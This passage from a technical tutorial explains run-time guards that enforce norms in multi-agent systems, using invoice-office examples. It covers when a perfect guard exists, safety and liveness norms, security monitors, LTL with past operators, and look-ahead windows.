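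A design-time method can also depend on the whole history. The survey in Villata's issue describes normative update, which Alechina, Dastani and Logan proposed in 2013, two years before the paper on guards. It works on the tree of all possible behaviours, in which every node represents a complete history, and removes every branch that violates a regimented norm. The extra freedom that Alechina and colleagues attribute to run-time enforcement therefore comes from taking the history into account, which a designer can also do before the system starts.

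### What only a run-time guard offers

A guard needs only the current state, the current content of its memory, and whatever part of the model it examines ahead of them, rather than the whole product. Suppose the office handles ten invoices in parallel. With six reachable combinations for each, the product has 6¹⁰ states, or about 60 million. The guard stores ten invoice states and ten yes-or-no facts, and a run of a thousand steps passes through at most 1,001 states of the product. The designer can also avoid the large product by treating each invoice separately, but only if the invoices do not affect one another, as they would if they shared a budget.

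The saving is smaller in systems with traps, because the guard may have to search a large part of the model while the agents wait. A builder who computes nothing in advance may also find out only during the run that no safe step is left. Alechina and colleagues suggest a compromise for norms such as "always *p*". Before the system starts, an algorithm lists the states to avoid, and at run time the guard only checks whether the next state is on the list.

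Norms can also change while the system is running. Huang and colleagues give the example of norms that differ between peacetime and wartime. The designer can put such a change into the product because both sets of rules and the event that triggers the switch are known in advance. Dell'Anna and colleagues consider less predictable changes. They sketch a component that monitors the running system, compares its behaviour with the norms and the overall objectives, and revises the norms. The designer cannot build a product for these revised norms because they do not exist yet, but an enforcer can switch to a new guard during the run.

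Suppose at noon the office starts requiring two approvals since the last edit. The old guard stored only whether an approval stood, so its record doesn't show whether an invoice from the morning has one approval or two. If new norms are expected, an enforcer should therefore keep a fuller record than the current norm requires. The builder also has to state when the new norm takes effect. If it applies to the whole history, a payment made at ten o'clock with one approval has already broken it, and a guard that allows only compliant continuations would deadlock.

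The third advantage concerns agents whose programs the builder does not know, for instance because another company supplies them. The builder may still be able to describe what the environment allows, as the invoice model with sixteen steps does. Verification of such a permissive model will often fail, and deleting steps from the model does not change agents that the builder cannot reprogram. Some component has to block those steps while the system runs, and that component is a guard even if a designer decided in advance which steps to block.

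A model of what the environment permits can be hard to obtain. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) notes that design-time methods for generating norms assume a complete model of the agents' behaviour. It proposes deriving norms from records of that behaviour instead, and proves that this problem is NP-complete.

Unknown agents may also join during the run. If agents apply the norm themselves, a newcomer must work out which norm is in force. Huang and colleagues show that this can be impossible. In their example, several consumers want the same goods from one producer, and a newcomer sees only who else is waiting. It observes the same sequence whether the producer serves the consumers in a fixed rotation or in the order of their requests. If the newcomer may cancel and repeat its order, it can tell the two norms apart, because a repeated order goes to the back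 of the queue. An enforcer with a guard can block an out-of-turn delivery even if the newcomer has not recognised the norm.

### Which method to use

Builders can combine the methods by verifying the programs they have and guarding the steps of the remaining agents. They can also model the guard together with the agents and verify the guarded system before it starts. This check can reveal a mistake in the guard's rules, while the guard protects against agents that behave in ways the builder didn't expect.

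| Situation | Method | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The builder has all the relevant programs, and they will not change | Verification | A positive result covers every run of the model, and no extra component has to run |
| The norm is an obligation without a deadline, and the builder has the programs | Verification | A guard may have to exclude compliant runs |
| Each violation is a single forbidden state or step, and the builder can change the system | Removal from the original model | Loses no compliant run |
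| Violations depend on earlier events, and the product is small | Removal from the product, or a guard with the same memory | Both allow the same runs |
| The product is too large to build | Guard that computes its answers during the run | The agents must be able to wait for each answer |
| Norms may change in ways that nobody can foresee | Guard with a full record of events | The builder must state when each new norm takes effect |
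| Some agents' programs are unknown or may change | Guard for those agents, verification for the others | The enforcer must control the steps it has to block |
| A mistake in the guard would be very costly | Verification of the guarded system, then the guard | The model must include everything the agents can do |

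## Testing whether any guard can enforce the norm

Before using a guard, a builder should check that a suitable one exists. For some combinations of norm and model, none does, even if the enforcer can block every step and has unlimited computing power. This is because a guard has to decide after a finite history, and some violations can't be detected from any finite history.

### Bad and good prefixes

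Computer scientists distinguish safety norms, under which something bad never happens, from liveness norms, under which something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both notions exact by considering finite sequences of states:

- A norm is a safety norm if every infinite sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right.
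- A norm is a liveness norm if every finite sequence has some continuation that complies.

"First come, first served" is a safety norm, because nothing can undo serving a later request before an earlier one. "The office eventually answers every query" is a liveness norm, because an answer can always come later. Adding a deadline turns the second norm into a safety norm. If the office has to answer within three steps, three steps without an answer violate the norm permanently.

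These definitions cover every conceivable sequence of states, but a guard only has to handle the runs of its model *M*. Alechina and colleagues therefore define prefixes relative to *M*. A *bad prefix* is a history that no compliant run of *M* continues, and a *good prefix* is a history that no violating run of *M* continues. "Wait, edit, wait, pay" is a bad prefix of the invoice norm. In the model with two branches, "*s*0, *s*1" is already a bad prefix of "always *p*", although *p* is still true at *s*1.

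After a good prefix, the agents have fulfilled the norm whatever they do next. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) call a norm co-safety if every compliant run has such a prefix, again counting all conceivable continuations. "Eventually *p*" is co-safety, since once *p* has been true, nothing later can change that. Some norms have neither good nor bad prefixes. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives the example of a requirement that something occur infinitely often, which no finite prefix can prove or refute. The producer's duty to fill every order is similar, because new orders keep arriving.

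The definitions by prefixes are the ones that matter for guards. Alechina and colleagues instead classify norms by the operators in the formula, which gives slightly different results. They count a formula as a safety norm if its only temporal operators are "always" and "next", and as a liveness norm if they are "eventually" and "until". The invoice norm contains "until", so it is not a safety norm by this rule, although every violation of it is visible at the moment of payment. Alpern and Schneider place "*a* until *b*" in neither class, because it combines a safety requirement, that *a* does not stop before *b* comes, with a liveness requirement, that *b* does come.

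### A norm that no guard enforces perfectly

The standard example from the 2015 paper has two states, *s*0 and *s*1, both of them initial. For instance, a customer's query could be open in *s*0 and answered in *s*1. The system can stay in *s*0 or move to *s*1, where it remains forever. The fact *p* is true only in *s*1, and the norm is "eventually *p*".

A run that starts in *s*0 either moves to *s*1 after finitely many states or stays in *s*0 forever. Only a run that stays forever violates the norm. Alechina and colleagues try two guards. The first always allows only *s*1 as the next state, which enforces the norm but also excludes the compliant run "*s*0, *s*0, *s*1, *s*1, …". The second allows every step, so a run can stay in *s*0 forever.

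No guard can block the run that stays in *s*0 forever while allowing every run that eventually leaves. To allow the runs that leave after one state in *s*0, after two, and so on for every number, a guard must permit another step in *s*0 after any finite stay. It then permits every step of the endless stay, so it allows that run too.

There is no optimal guard either. Any guard that enforces the norm must make the run leave *s*0 after some number *n* of states, a deadline that the norm does not contain. Another guard can force the exit one state later, which allows all the same runs and one more.

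This problem also arises in supervisory control theory. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (Majumdar and Schmuck, 2020) describes supervisors that, like guards, map the past to the set of events that may come next. In one example, a machine can repeat a loop, but the specification requires it to keep returning to a state outside the loop. For any *n*, a supervisor can allow *n* repetitions and then disable the loop. No supervisor can disable it "eventually" without fixing *n*, so none is maximally permissive. For processes that terminate, a maximally permissive solution always exists.

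Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, in *Permissive strategies*, also report that a parity game, in which two players move along a graph without end, may have no winning strategy that includes the behaviours of all winning strategies. But there is always a winning strategy that includes the behaviours of all memoryless winning strategies, which depend only on the current position. This helps little in the two-state model, because the only memoryless way to comply from *s*0 is to leave at once.

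### The exact condition

The argument about the endless stay applies to every guard. A guard that allows every finite history of a run also allows the run, because each step of the run belongs to one of those histories.

This leads to an exact test. Some deadlock-free guard perfectly enforces a norm over *M* if and only if two conditions hold:

1. Every violating run of *M* that starts in an initial state has a bad prefix.
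2. Every initial state has at least one compliant run.

The first condition is necessary because a guard that enforces the norm perfectly must allow every compliant run. If a violating run has no bad prefix, each of its histories also begins some compliant run, so the guard allows every history and therefore the violating run itself. The second condition is necessary because a guard controls a system's steps but not its starting state. If the system starts in a state without a compliant run, a deadlock-free guard has to let it continue, and the system will break the norm.

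The two conditions are also sufficient, because when both hold, the guard that Alechina and colleagues call canonical enforces the norm. This guard opens a next state exactly when some compliant run continues through it, so it never blocks a step of a compliant run. It cannot deadlock, because condition 2 provides a first step and each step it opens lies on a compliant run that provides the next one. No history it allows is a bad prefix, so by condition 1 every run it allows complies.

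Condition 1 also has a short mathematical form. Let φ be the set of compliant runs, let pfx(φ) be the set of all their finite beginnings, and let lim(*L*) be the set of infinite sequences that have infinitely many beginnings in *L*. The condition is then

lim(pfx(φ)) = φ.

The left side always contains φ. In the two-state model it also contains the run that stays in *s*0 forever, because every finite prefix of that run is also the start of a compliant run. Majumdar and Schmuck call the left side the topological closure of φ and point out that the runs a supervisor allows always form a closed set. The proof doesn't use LTL, so the test also works for norms that LTL cannot express, such as the norm that the office never makes more payments than it has given approvals.

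### What the published propositions establish

The bad prefixes are the histories after which the canonical guard opens nothing. No deadlock-free guard can enforce the norm from a bad prefix onward (Proposition 4 of the 2015 paper). If the bad prefix is a single initial state, condition 2 fails and no guard enforces the norm at all. If it is longer, a guard may still be able to keep the system from reaching it, as the guard in the model with two branches does by closing *s*1.

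According to Proposition 5, no guard can enforce a norm perfectly if the canonical guard does not enforce it. The printed proof covers only the case where the canonical guard allows a violating run. The canonical guard can also fail by deadlocking, but only in an initial state without a compliant run, where Proposition 4 applies. The converse of Proposition 5 also holds, because the canonical guard never excludes a compliant run. A builder can therefore determine whether any guard enforces the norm perfectly by checking only the canonical guard.

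According to Proposition 8, a guard that looks far enough ahead can perfectly enforce every safety norm in every transition system. The proposition needs condition 2 but omits it. In the two-state model, "always *p*" is a safety norm, but *p* is false in *s*0, so if the system starts there, it has already broken the norm and no guard can prevent this. The omission matters because Alechina and colleagues treat every state as initial unless they specify otherwise. They do state the condition in a later example about models in which every state can repeat. The builder can meet it by ensuring that the system never starts in *s*0.

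Proposition 11 states that guards cannot perfectly enforce liveness norms "in general". The proof is the two-state model, which shows that perfect enforcement is impossible for some liveness norms in some models, though it may still be possible in other cases.

### How the model changes the answer

Suppose the office can also delete the query. Deletion leads to a third state, *s*2, where *p* is false and the system stays forever. The norm is still "eventually *p*", and the system starts in *s*0. Whether a perfect guard exists depends on which steps the model contains.

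| Possible next states from *s*0 | Violating runs | Does each have a bad prefix? | Perfect guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*0, *s*1 | Stay in *s*0 for ever | No | None |
| *s*1 | None | Nothing to check | Opens every step |
| *s*1, *s*2 | Move to *s*2 | Yes: "*s*0, *s*2" | Closes *s*2 |
| *s*0, *s*1, *s*2 | Stay in *s*0 for ever, or move to *s*2 at some point | Not the endless stay | None |

In the second row, the model makes the answer unavoidable, so no run violates the norm and the guard has nothing to prevent. This is a counterexample to the 2015 paper's remark that guards cannot perfectly enforce a norm that no finite history violates. The remark is correct if we add the condition that at least one run violates the norm. In the third row, the norm can be violated, but only by a step that the office cannot undo. The formula is still a liveness norm, but in this model every violation is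 visible in a finite history, and a guard can prevent it.

For "eventually *p*", the builder can test whether a perfect guard exists by searching the model's graph. No perfect guard exists if, before *p* has ever been true, the system can reach a loop of states where *p* is false but from which it can still reach a state where *p* is true. The agents could then go round the loop forever while *p* remained reachable. If there is no such loop, a perfect guard exists as long as every initial state has a path to *p*.

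Run-time verification depends on the model in a similar way. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) notes that knowing how a system behaves can change whether a property can be monitored.

The builder can skip the search for violating runs if the formula is a safety norm for all conceivable sequences. Condition 1 then holds in every model, and the builder only has to check the initial states. Deciding whether a formula has this property is a PSPACE problem, according to *Towards Partial Monitoring*, so the memory required grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but the time may grow exponentially.

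### The part of a norm that a guard can always protect

If a norm fails only the first condition, a guard can still enforce part of it perfectly. Alpern and Schneider prove that every norm can be split into a safety norm and a liveness norm, so that a sequence complies with the original exactly when it satisfies both. Their safety part is the smallest safety norm that includes all the compliant runs. Their liveness part includes every sequence except those that satisfy the safety part but violate the original norm.

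Suppose the office must not pay before its first approval (the safety part) and must eventually approve (the liveness part). The canonical guard allows exactly the runs that satisfy the safety part, so it blocks every premature payment but lets the office wait forever without approving. For "eventually *p*" in the two-state model, the safety part excludes no run, so the canonical guard blocks nothing. A guard that also enforces the liveness part has to impose a deadline, which blocks some compliant runs.

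### Monitors that halt a program

Computer security researchers found a similar limit before the work on guards. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) examines which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only halt the program, as his security automata do. Firewalls and many operating system mechanisms work this way. Such a monitor has no information about what the program might do later.

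Schneider shows that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot accept an unacceptable sequence in the hope that later steps will repair it. It also has to reject every bad execution after a finite number of steps. In one of his examples, once a customer has paid, the provider is allowed to do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this policy, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the provider might stop.

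Some policies do not divide individual executions into good and bad ones. For example, whether a program leaks a secret through its output depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. A single run cannot show this, so a ban on leaks is not a norm in the sense used for guards. An enforcer can only apply a stricter norm that rules out leaks along with some harmless behaviour.

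*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) makes the limit precise for monitors that must leave compliant executions unchanged. A halting monitor can enforce a safety property if the empty sequence satisfies the property and the monitor can compute whether a given finite sequence satisfies it. Like the condition on initial states, the requirement on the empty sequence gives the monitor an acceptable option. But halting is easier to achieve than a compliant run. In the model with two branches, a halting monitor can let the system reach *s*2 and then stop it, whereas a deadlock-free guard has to prevent the system from reaching *s*2.

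### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti and colleagues then define more powerful monitors, called *edit automata*, which can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions of their own. Such a monitor can report an action to the program as done while holding back its effect, then release the held-back actions once their sequence complies with the policy. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

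One example is a policy that any program that acts must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back every action until the program performs the audit, then releases them all. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect, which also complies with the policy. Because this policy is a liveness property, no halting monitor can enforce it without interfering with compliant programs.

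The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, under which an infinite sequence complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. The rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens is not a renewal property. A program can obey it by closing each resource only after opening the next, but some resource is then open at every moment after the start, and the monitor would wait forever for a point at which all are closed.

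A guard cannot use this method, because a step that it opens takes effect immediately. Doing nothing also has a different result here. In the audit example the empty sequence complies, but an office that does nothing about a query still produces a run, in which the customer waits forever. Inserting the answer would not give perfect enforcement either, because the monitor would have to choose when to insert it and would then alter runs in which the agents would have answered later.

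Holding actions back also has practical limits. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email if the program needs the reply before it can continue. But when all the effects stay inside one system, as in a database, a builder can use this method for an obligation that no guard enforces perfectly.

### What a guard gains by knowing the model

Schneider left open how much power a monitor would gain from information about possible future executions. The two conditions settle this question for guards. A guard that knows the model can detect traps, as in the example with two branches, and can enforce some liveness norms that it otherwise could not.

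When the office is about to delete a query, a monitor without a model has no basis for intervening, because it cannot rule out an answer after the deletion. A guard with a model can detect that no step leads out of *s*2, so it blocks entry to that state. However, the model does not help if the office only postpones its answer, because the office can still answer after every history.

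## Writing the guard in temporal logic with past operators

A guard must give an answer for every history. Even the small invoice office has infinitely many histories, so no builder can list all the answers. Alechina and colleagues therefore describe guards with formulas. They write norms in ordinary LTL and guards in LTL with past operators.

### Yesterday, once and since

The positions of a run start at 0. At position *i*, the three past operators have these truth conditions:

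- **Yesterday** *a*: *i* is greater than 0, and *a* is true at position *i* − 1.
- **Once** *a*: *a* is true at some position *j* ≤ *i*.
- *a* **since** *b*: *b* is true at some position *j* ≤ *i*, and *a* is true at every position after *j* up to and including *i*.

In the invoice office, they have the following values along the history "wait, approve, wait, edit".

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
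| State | wait | approve | wait | edit |
| yesterday approve | false | false | true | false |
| once approve | false | true | true | true |
| not edit since approve | false | true | true | false |

"Yesterday approve" is true only directly after the approval, while "once approve" stays true forever. A payment has to meet the condition "not edit since approve", which becomes true with the approval and false again with the edit. It is also false at position 0, before any edit, because "since" requires its second argument, here "approve", to have been true at some point.

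### The invoice guard as a formula

The guard formula for the invoice is

pay implies (not edit since approve).

The enforcer decides whether a state is open by adding it to the history as a candidate and evaluating the formula at that state. The candidates *wait*, *edit* and *approve* always pass, because an implication is true when its first half is false. The candidate *pay* passes only if an approval still stands.

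The next table follows the office through "wait, approve, wait, edit, wait, approve, pay".

| Position | State | Is "not edit since approve" true? | Is *pay* open as the next state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wait | no | no |
| 1 | approve | yes | yes |
| 2 | wait | yes | yes |
| 3 | edit | no | no |
| 4 | wait | no | no |
| 5 | approve | yes | yes |
| 6 | pay | yes | yes |

The last two columns agree because a payment is neither an edit nor an approval, so adding it to the history does not change the value of "not edit since approve". The enforcer can compute the next value from the previous value and the new state, without rereading the history.

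### What past operators save

With past operators, the invoice norm is "always (pay implies (not edit since approve))", which has two temporal operators and mentions three facts, once each. The version with future operators, written out in full, is "((not pay until approve) or always not pay), and always (if edit then ((not pay until approve) or always not pay))", which has five temporal operators and seven mentions of facts. It is also harder to check because it describes a ban on payment that edits start and approvals end, whereas the past version states directly what must be true of each payment.

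Past operators do not add expressive power to LTL over infinite runs. For every formula that uses them, there is a formula with only future operators that is true at the first position of exactly the same runs. But the future formula may be exponentially longer. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002) gave what they believed to be the first direct proof of this in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, and Markey (2003) devoted a separate paper to the result, *Temporal Logic with Past is Exponentially More Succinct*.

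The proof works for a norm that an office might have. Suppose each state of a run shows one request with *n* yes-or-no attributes and the decision on it. The norm requires that any request with the same attributes as the first one gets the same decision. A formula for this norm can use past operators to refer to the first state from any later one, and its length grows only in proportion to *n*.

Suppose a formula *F* with only future operators expresses the same norm. The truth of *F* at a position does not depend on anything before it, so "always *F*" applies the norm afresh from every position onward. It therefore requires that any two requests with the same attributes get the same decision. An automaton that checks this has to store a decision for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of attributes (1,024 for ten attributes), which takes at least on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. A formula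 can be translated into an automaton whose size is at most exponential in the formula's length, so the length of *F* must grow like 2ⁿ.

The shorter formulas do not make verification harder in the worst case, because LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete with or without past operators. In restricted languages, past operators can add expressive power. *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021) shows that a fragment of LTL with past, which can express every safety property of the full language, loses some of them without its past operators.

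### From a formula to a guard

The invoice formula is one case of a general definition. For a formula γ and a system *M*, Alechina and colleagues define the guard

*G*(*h*) = { *s* : some run of *M* begins with *hs*, and γ is true on that run at position |*h*| }.

Here *hs* is the history *h* followed by the candidate *s*, and |*h*| is the number of states in *h*, which is also the position of the candidate because positions start at 0. A guard defined by a formula returns only states that the system can reach in one step, because *hs* has to be the beginning of a run.

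If γ is a *pure past* formula, one without future operators, it has the same value at the candidate in every run that begins with *hs*. The words "some run" then make no difference, and the enforcer needs the model only to determine which steps exist.

Every safety norm that LTL can express can be written as "always α", where α is a pure past formula, and every formula of this form expresses a safety property. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022) state this result in *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* and credit it to Chang and colleagues (1992) and Thomas (1988). Past operators are enough because, on finite sequences, pure past formulas evaluated at the last state have the same expressive power as ordinary LTL. Cimatti and colleagues credit this second result to Thomas and to Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck's *The glory of the past* (1985). A pure past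 formula can therefore express "the history so far can still be continued without a violation", and the norm requires this to be true always.

The obvious guard formula is α itself. The guard then allows exactly the runs on which α is true at every position after the first. It enforces the norm perfectly if and only if α is true in every initial state and the guard is deadlock-free. The invoice guard meets both conditions, because the office starts in *wait* and can always wait.

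The same method fails in the model with two branches. For the norm "always *p*", α is *p*, and the resulting guard deadlocks in *s*2. α takes into account every conceivable continuation, including those the system cannot produce.

A formula with future operators can use the model to avoid the trap. If the guard formula is "always *p*", the guard closes *s*1 at the start. But the guard opens a candidate if any continuation makes the formula true, and it does not force the agents to follow that continuation. In the invoice office, the guards for "next wait" and "next edit" each open every state, because the office can wait or edit after any of them. The guard for "next wait and next edit" opens none, because no state is both *wait* and *edit*. Joining two pure past formulas with "and" gives a guard that opens the states both original guards open, but a builder cannot rely on this for formulas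 that look ahead.

A builder can also work out the future parts of a formula in advance. According to a theorem by Gabbay that Laroussinie and colleagues cite, every formula is equivalent to pure past and pure future formulas joined by "and", "or" and "not". For each state, the builder can compute which combinations of the future formulas are possible from there, and then replace those formulas with the names of suitable states. In the model with two branches, "always *p*" becomes "the state is not *s*1, *s*2 or *s*3", which has the same effect as a list of states to avoid. This method requires a fact that names each state, and Gabbay's direct translation can make the formula enormously longer.

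### The canonical guard

A norm is true or false at the first position of a run, but a guard formula is judged at the candidate. Alechina and colleagues bridge this gap by giving the canonical guard the formula

once (first and φ).

Here φ is the norm, and "first" is a formula true only at position 0. Evaluated at the candidate state, the formula holds exactly when the whole run, from its beginning, complies with φ. The guard therefore allows a state exactly when some compliant run continues through it.

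The 2015 paper expresses "first" as "yesterday false", where "false" is a formula that is never true. Under the paper's definition, "yesterday false" is never true either, because every "yesterday" formula is false at position 0, and at any later position "false" would have to have been true one step earlier. Taken literally, the canonical guard therefore opens nothing after any history. The paper's fifth proposition would then imply that no guard can perfectly enforce any norm, although the paper gives an example of perfect enforcement.

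The correct expression for the first position is "not yesterday true". "Yesterday true" holds at every position that has an earlier one, so its negation holds only at position 0. Laroussinie and colleagues mark the first position in this way. The printed version may come from a variant called *weak yesterday*, which differs from "yesterday" only in that it is always true at position 0. "Weak yesterday false" therefore holds only at position 0, and *A temporal logic of epistemic and normative justifications* (2021) uses it to mark that position.

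By Proposition 2 of the 2015 paper, if γ implies γ′ at every position of every run, then the guard for γ′ is at least as general as the guard for γ in every system. This holds because any run that makes γ true at the candidate also makes γ′ true there. For example, "not pay" implies "pay implies (not edit since approve)", so the invoice guard is at least as general as the guard that never opens *pay*. For a single system, the implication only needs to hold on that system's runs.

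Proposition 3 correctly states that the canonical guard is optimal if it is deadlock-free and enforces the norm. The canonical guard never blocks a step of a compliant run, so another guard could add only runs that violate the norm. But the paper's proof relies on the false claim that, under these conditions, the canonical guard is the most general guard that enforces the norm.

Proposition 2 provides a counterexample. If the whole invoice norm holds from the first position, then "pay implies (not edit since approve)" holds at every later position, so the invoice guard is at least as general as the canonical guard. After "wait, pay", the invoice guard still opens every state except *pay*, but the canonical guard opens nothing. The invoice guard is therefore strictly more general, even though both guards enforce the norm and allow the same runs. The claim is correct if the comparison covers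 only histories that the competing guard allows.

### Whether LTL can express real norms

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, questions whether LTL is suitable for real norms at all. His example is a fictional privacy act, based on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
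3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A firm without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. This excuses the offence of collecting the personal information, but the firm never had permission to collect it, so its collection of medical information remains illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, and all of them agreed.

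In his LTL version, "forbidden" becomes "always not" and "permitted" becomes "eventually". One of the formulas for the third section then means that if the firm never collects personal information, it never collects medical information. The firm did collect personal information, so this formula is true whatever it does with medical information. The other formulas are also true, so the illegal conduct counts as compliant.

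Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault, since "permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". They sort the runs directly:

| Class | Condition in LTL |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | Always: there is a court order, or the firm collects neither kind of information |
| Weakly compliant | The firm collects personal information without an order at least once, eventually destroys it each time, and never collects medical information without an order |
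| Violating | Eventually, without an order, the firm collects medical information, or collects personal information that it never destroys |

Every run falls into exactly one class, and the firm's run is a violation.

Governatori anticipated such an answer. He concedes that his example defeats only one formalisation, and that one could first work out which runs breach the norms and then write formulas to match. But he considers this approach useless, because people have to do all the legal reasoning before using the logic.

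The reply is sufficient for a guard, which needs a correct division of the runs but does not have to derive it from the text of the act. Governatori's objection matters more when the law changes. Suppose that consent becomes a second ground for collecting personal information. In a logic with its own concept of permission, the builder would change the first section, and the effect on medical information would follow. In LTL, the builder has to notice that the third section depends on the first and change the formulas accordingly. Defining "permitted" as an abbreviation would reduce this to one change, but only if the builder had seen the connection when writing the original formulas.

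The builder must also decide which class the guard should enforce. To allow only fully compliant runs, the guard formula is "order or (not personal and not medical)". If excused offences are also acceptable, the duty to destroy the data needs a deadline, because the firm could otherwise put it off forever. Alechina, Dastani and Logan remark that a real norm would set a time limit, such as the next state. The guard formula is then "(medical implies order) and (yesterday (personal and not order) implies destroy)". After the firm illegally collects personal information, this guard allows only states in which the firm destroys it.

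Researchers have continued to use both kinds of logic. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) represents moral and social norms directly in LTL, for agents whose actions have uncertain outcomes. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni regard defeasible deontic logics, in which exceptions can override general duties, as the natural way to specify norms, but they describe integrating these logics efficiently into learning agents as an open problem.

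LTL has a narrower limit with repeated obligations. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) points out that when an obligation repeats, each violation must be matched to its deadline, and adds time variables to a logic with past operators. The same difficulty can affect a guard. One answer satisfies "always (if query then an answer within three steps)" for two queries that arrive in quick succession. If each query needs its own answer, the model must contain facts that tell the queries apart.

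### Common errors

Many faulty guards contain a correct formula that the enforcer evaluates at the wrong position. Suppose the enforcer evaluates the invoice formula at the last state of the history instead of at the candidate next state. After "wait", the formula is true because nobody is paying, so the enforcer opens every next state, including *pay*. The formula becomes false only after the unapproved payment, and the enforcer then closes every next state. Alechina and colleagues note that one could equally well interpret the guard at the end of the history, but the formula then has to change to "next (pay implies (not edit since approve))".

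Using the future version of the invoice norm as the guard formula causes a related error. The past and future versions agree at the first position of every run, but the guard formula is evaluated later in the run. At a candidate *pay*, "not pay until approve" and "always not pay" are both false, so the guard never allows *pay*, even directly after an approval. The canonical guard avoids this by evaluating the norm at the first position.

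The first state needs a separate check, because a guard does not control it. The check is easy for pure past formulas. At the first position, "yesterday *a*" is false and "*a* since *b*" has the same value as *b*, as *Deciding the Common Fragment of CTL with Past and LTL* (2026) notes. The invoice formula therefore reduces to "pay implies approve", which is false in *pay*. If the office could start in *pay*, the guard would still be deadlock-free, but it would allow runs that begin with a violation.

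Even specialists can overlook the first state. Markey's slides for *Temporal logic with forgettable past* give two versions of the rule that no paper is accepted before its submission. The past version forbids acceptance in any state where "yesterday (never submitted so far)" holds. The future version is "not (not submitted until accepted)". The slides present the two as equivalent at the first position, but they differ if the paper is accepted in the first state. This violates the future version but not the past version, because "yesterday" is false there. Replacing "yesterday" with "weak yesterday" corrects the mistake.

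A past formula can also depend on too much of the history. Laroussinie and colleagues describe an alarm that may ring only if there has been a problem. If someone resets the alarm, "once problem" still counts problems from before the reset. The invoice guard has the same fault if the office handles several invoices in sequence in the same run, because the approval of one invoice still stands when the next arrives. If *new* marks the arrival of an invoice, the correct formula is "pay implies (not (edit or new) since approve)". Laroussinie and colleagues propose a more general remedy, an operator "now" that discards everything before the current position. But it raises the complexity of model checking from PSPACE-complete to EXPSPACE-complete, so "since" is the computationally easier solution where it is sufficient.

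Finally, rules that are harmless on their own can together leave no option open. Suppose the office adds the rule that it must pay a corrected invoice immediately, with the guard formula "yesterday edit implies pay". After an edit, this rule closes every state except *pay*, and the invoice rule closes *pay*. The builder can test for such deadlocks before the system starts. The canonical guard for the combined norm avoids the deadlock by never opening *edit*, so the office could no longer correct an invoice. The builder then has to change one of the two rules, for instance by requiring approval instead of payment immediately after an edit.

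## Choosing how far ahead the guard must look

The canonical guard allows a state if some infinite compliant run continues through it. Because agents wait while an enforcer decides, it may be able to examine only a few future steps, and if it examines too few, it can let the system into a trap. Alechina and colleagues ask how many steps are enough. A builder can calculate this number from the model for prohibitions, but there may be no such number for obligations without a deadline, although the 2015 paper gives one.

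### Windows and views

A *window* is the number *W* of future steps that the guard may examine. The *view* of a run ρ at position *i* is the part of the run from its start to the edge of the window:

view(ρ, *i*) = the states of ρ from position 0 to position *i* + *W*.

Suppose the invoice office follows the run "wait, edit, approve, pay, wait, …" and has reached position 1. With a window of 2, the view is "wait, edit, approve, pay", where the first two states are the history and the other two are possible future states. The window limits only how much of the future the guard sees, so the guard still has the complete history.

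After a history *h*, the system is at position |*h*| − 1. The *window-filtered guard* for a formula γ is

*G*(*h*) = { *s* : some run ρ of *M* begins with *hs*, and γ is true on view(ρ, |*h*| − 1) }.

With a window of *W*, the view contains the history, the candidate *s* and the *W* − 1 states after *s*. A window of 1 ends at the candidate, which is enough for a pure past formula such as "pay implies (not edit since approve)", because later states don't affect its truth. The window size matters when the guard formula refers to the future, as the canonical guard does if it contains the norm "always *p*".

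### Truth at the edge of a view

LTL defines truth on infinite runs, but a view is finite. Even if *p* is true in every state of the view, "always *p*" could still fail in the state after it. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) describe a three-valued logic that leaves such cases undecided, much like a monitor's "inconclusive" verdict. A guard, however, must either open the state or close it.

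*Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues) distinguishes three rules for such cases. The weak rule counts a doubtful formula as true, and the strong rule counts it as false. The neutral rule requires as much evidence as a finite path can reasonably provide. For "eventually *p*", it requires a state in view where *p* holds, since one such state proves the formula. For "always *p*", which no finite path can prove, it requires only that *p* has not failed in view.

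| Formula and view | Weak rule | Neutral rule | Strong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "always *p*", with *p* true in every state of the view | true | true | false |
| "eventually *p*", with *p* false in every state of the view | true | false | false |

Alechina and colleagues use the neutral rule, which they describe as essentially pessimistic because a guard should open a state only if its formula is definitely true. The rule is pessimistic for "eventually *p*", which counts as false until the view contains a state where *p* is true. But it is optimistic for prohibitions, because "always *p*" counts as true until the view contains a violation. The strong rule would be pessimistic for prohibitions too, but a guard that applied it to "always *p*" would never open any state.

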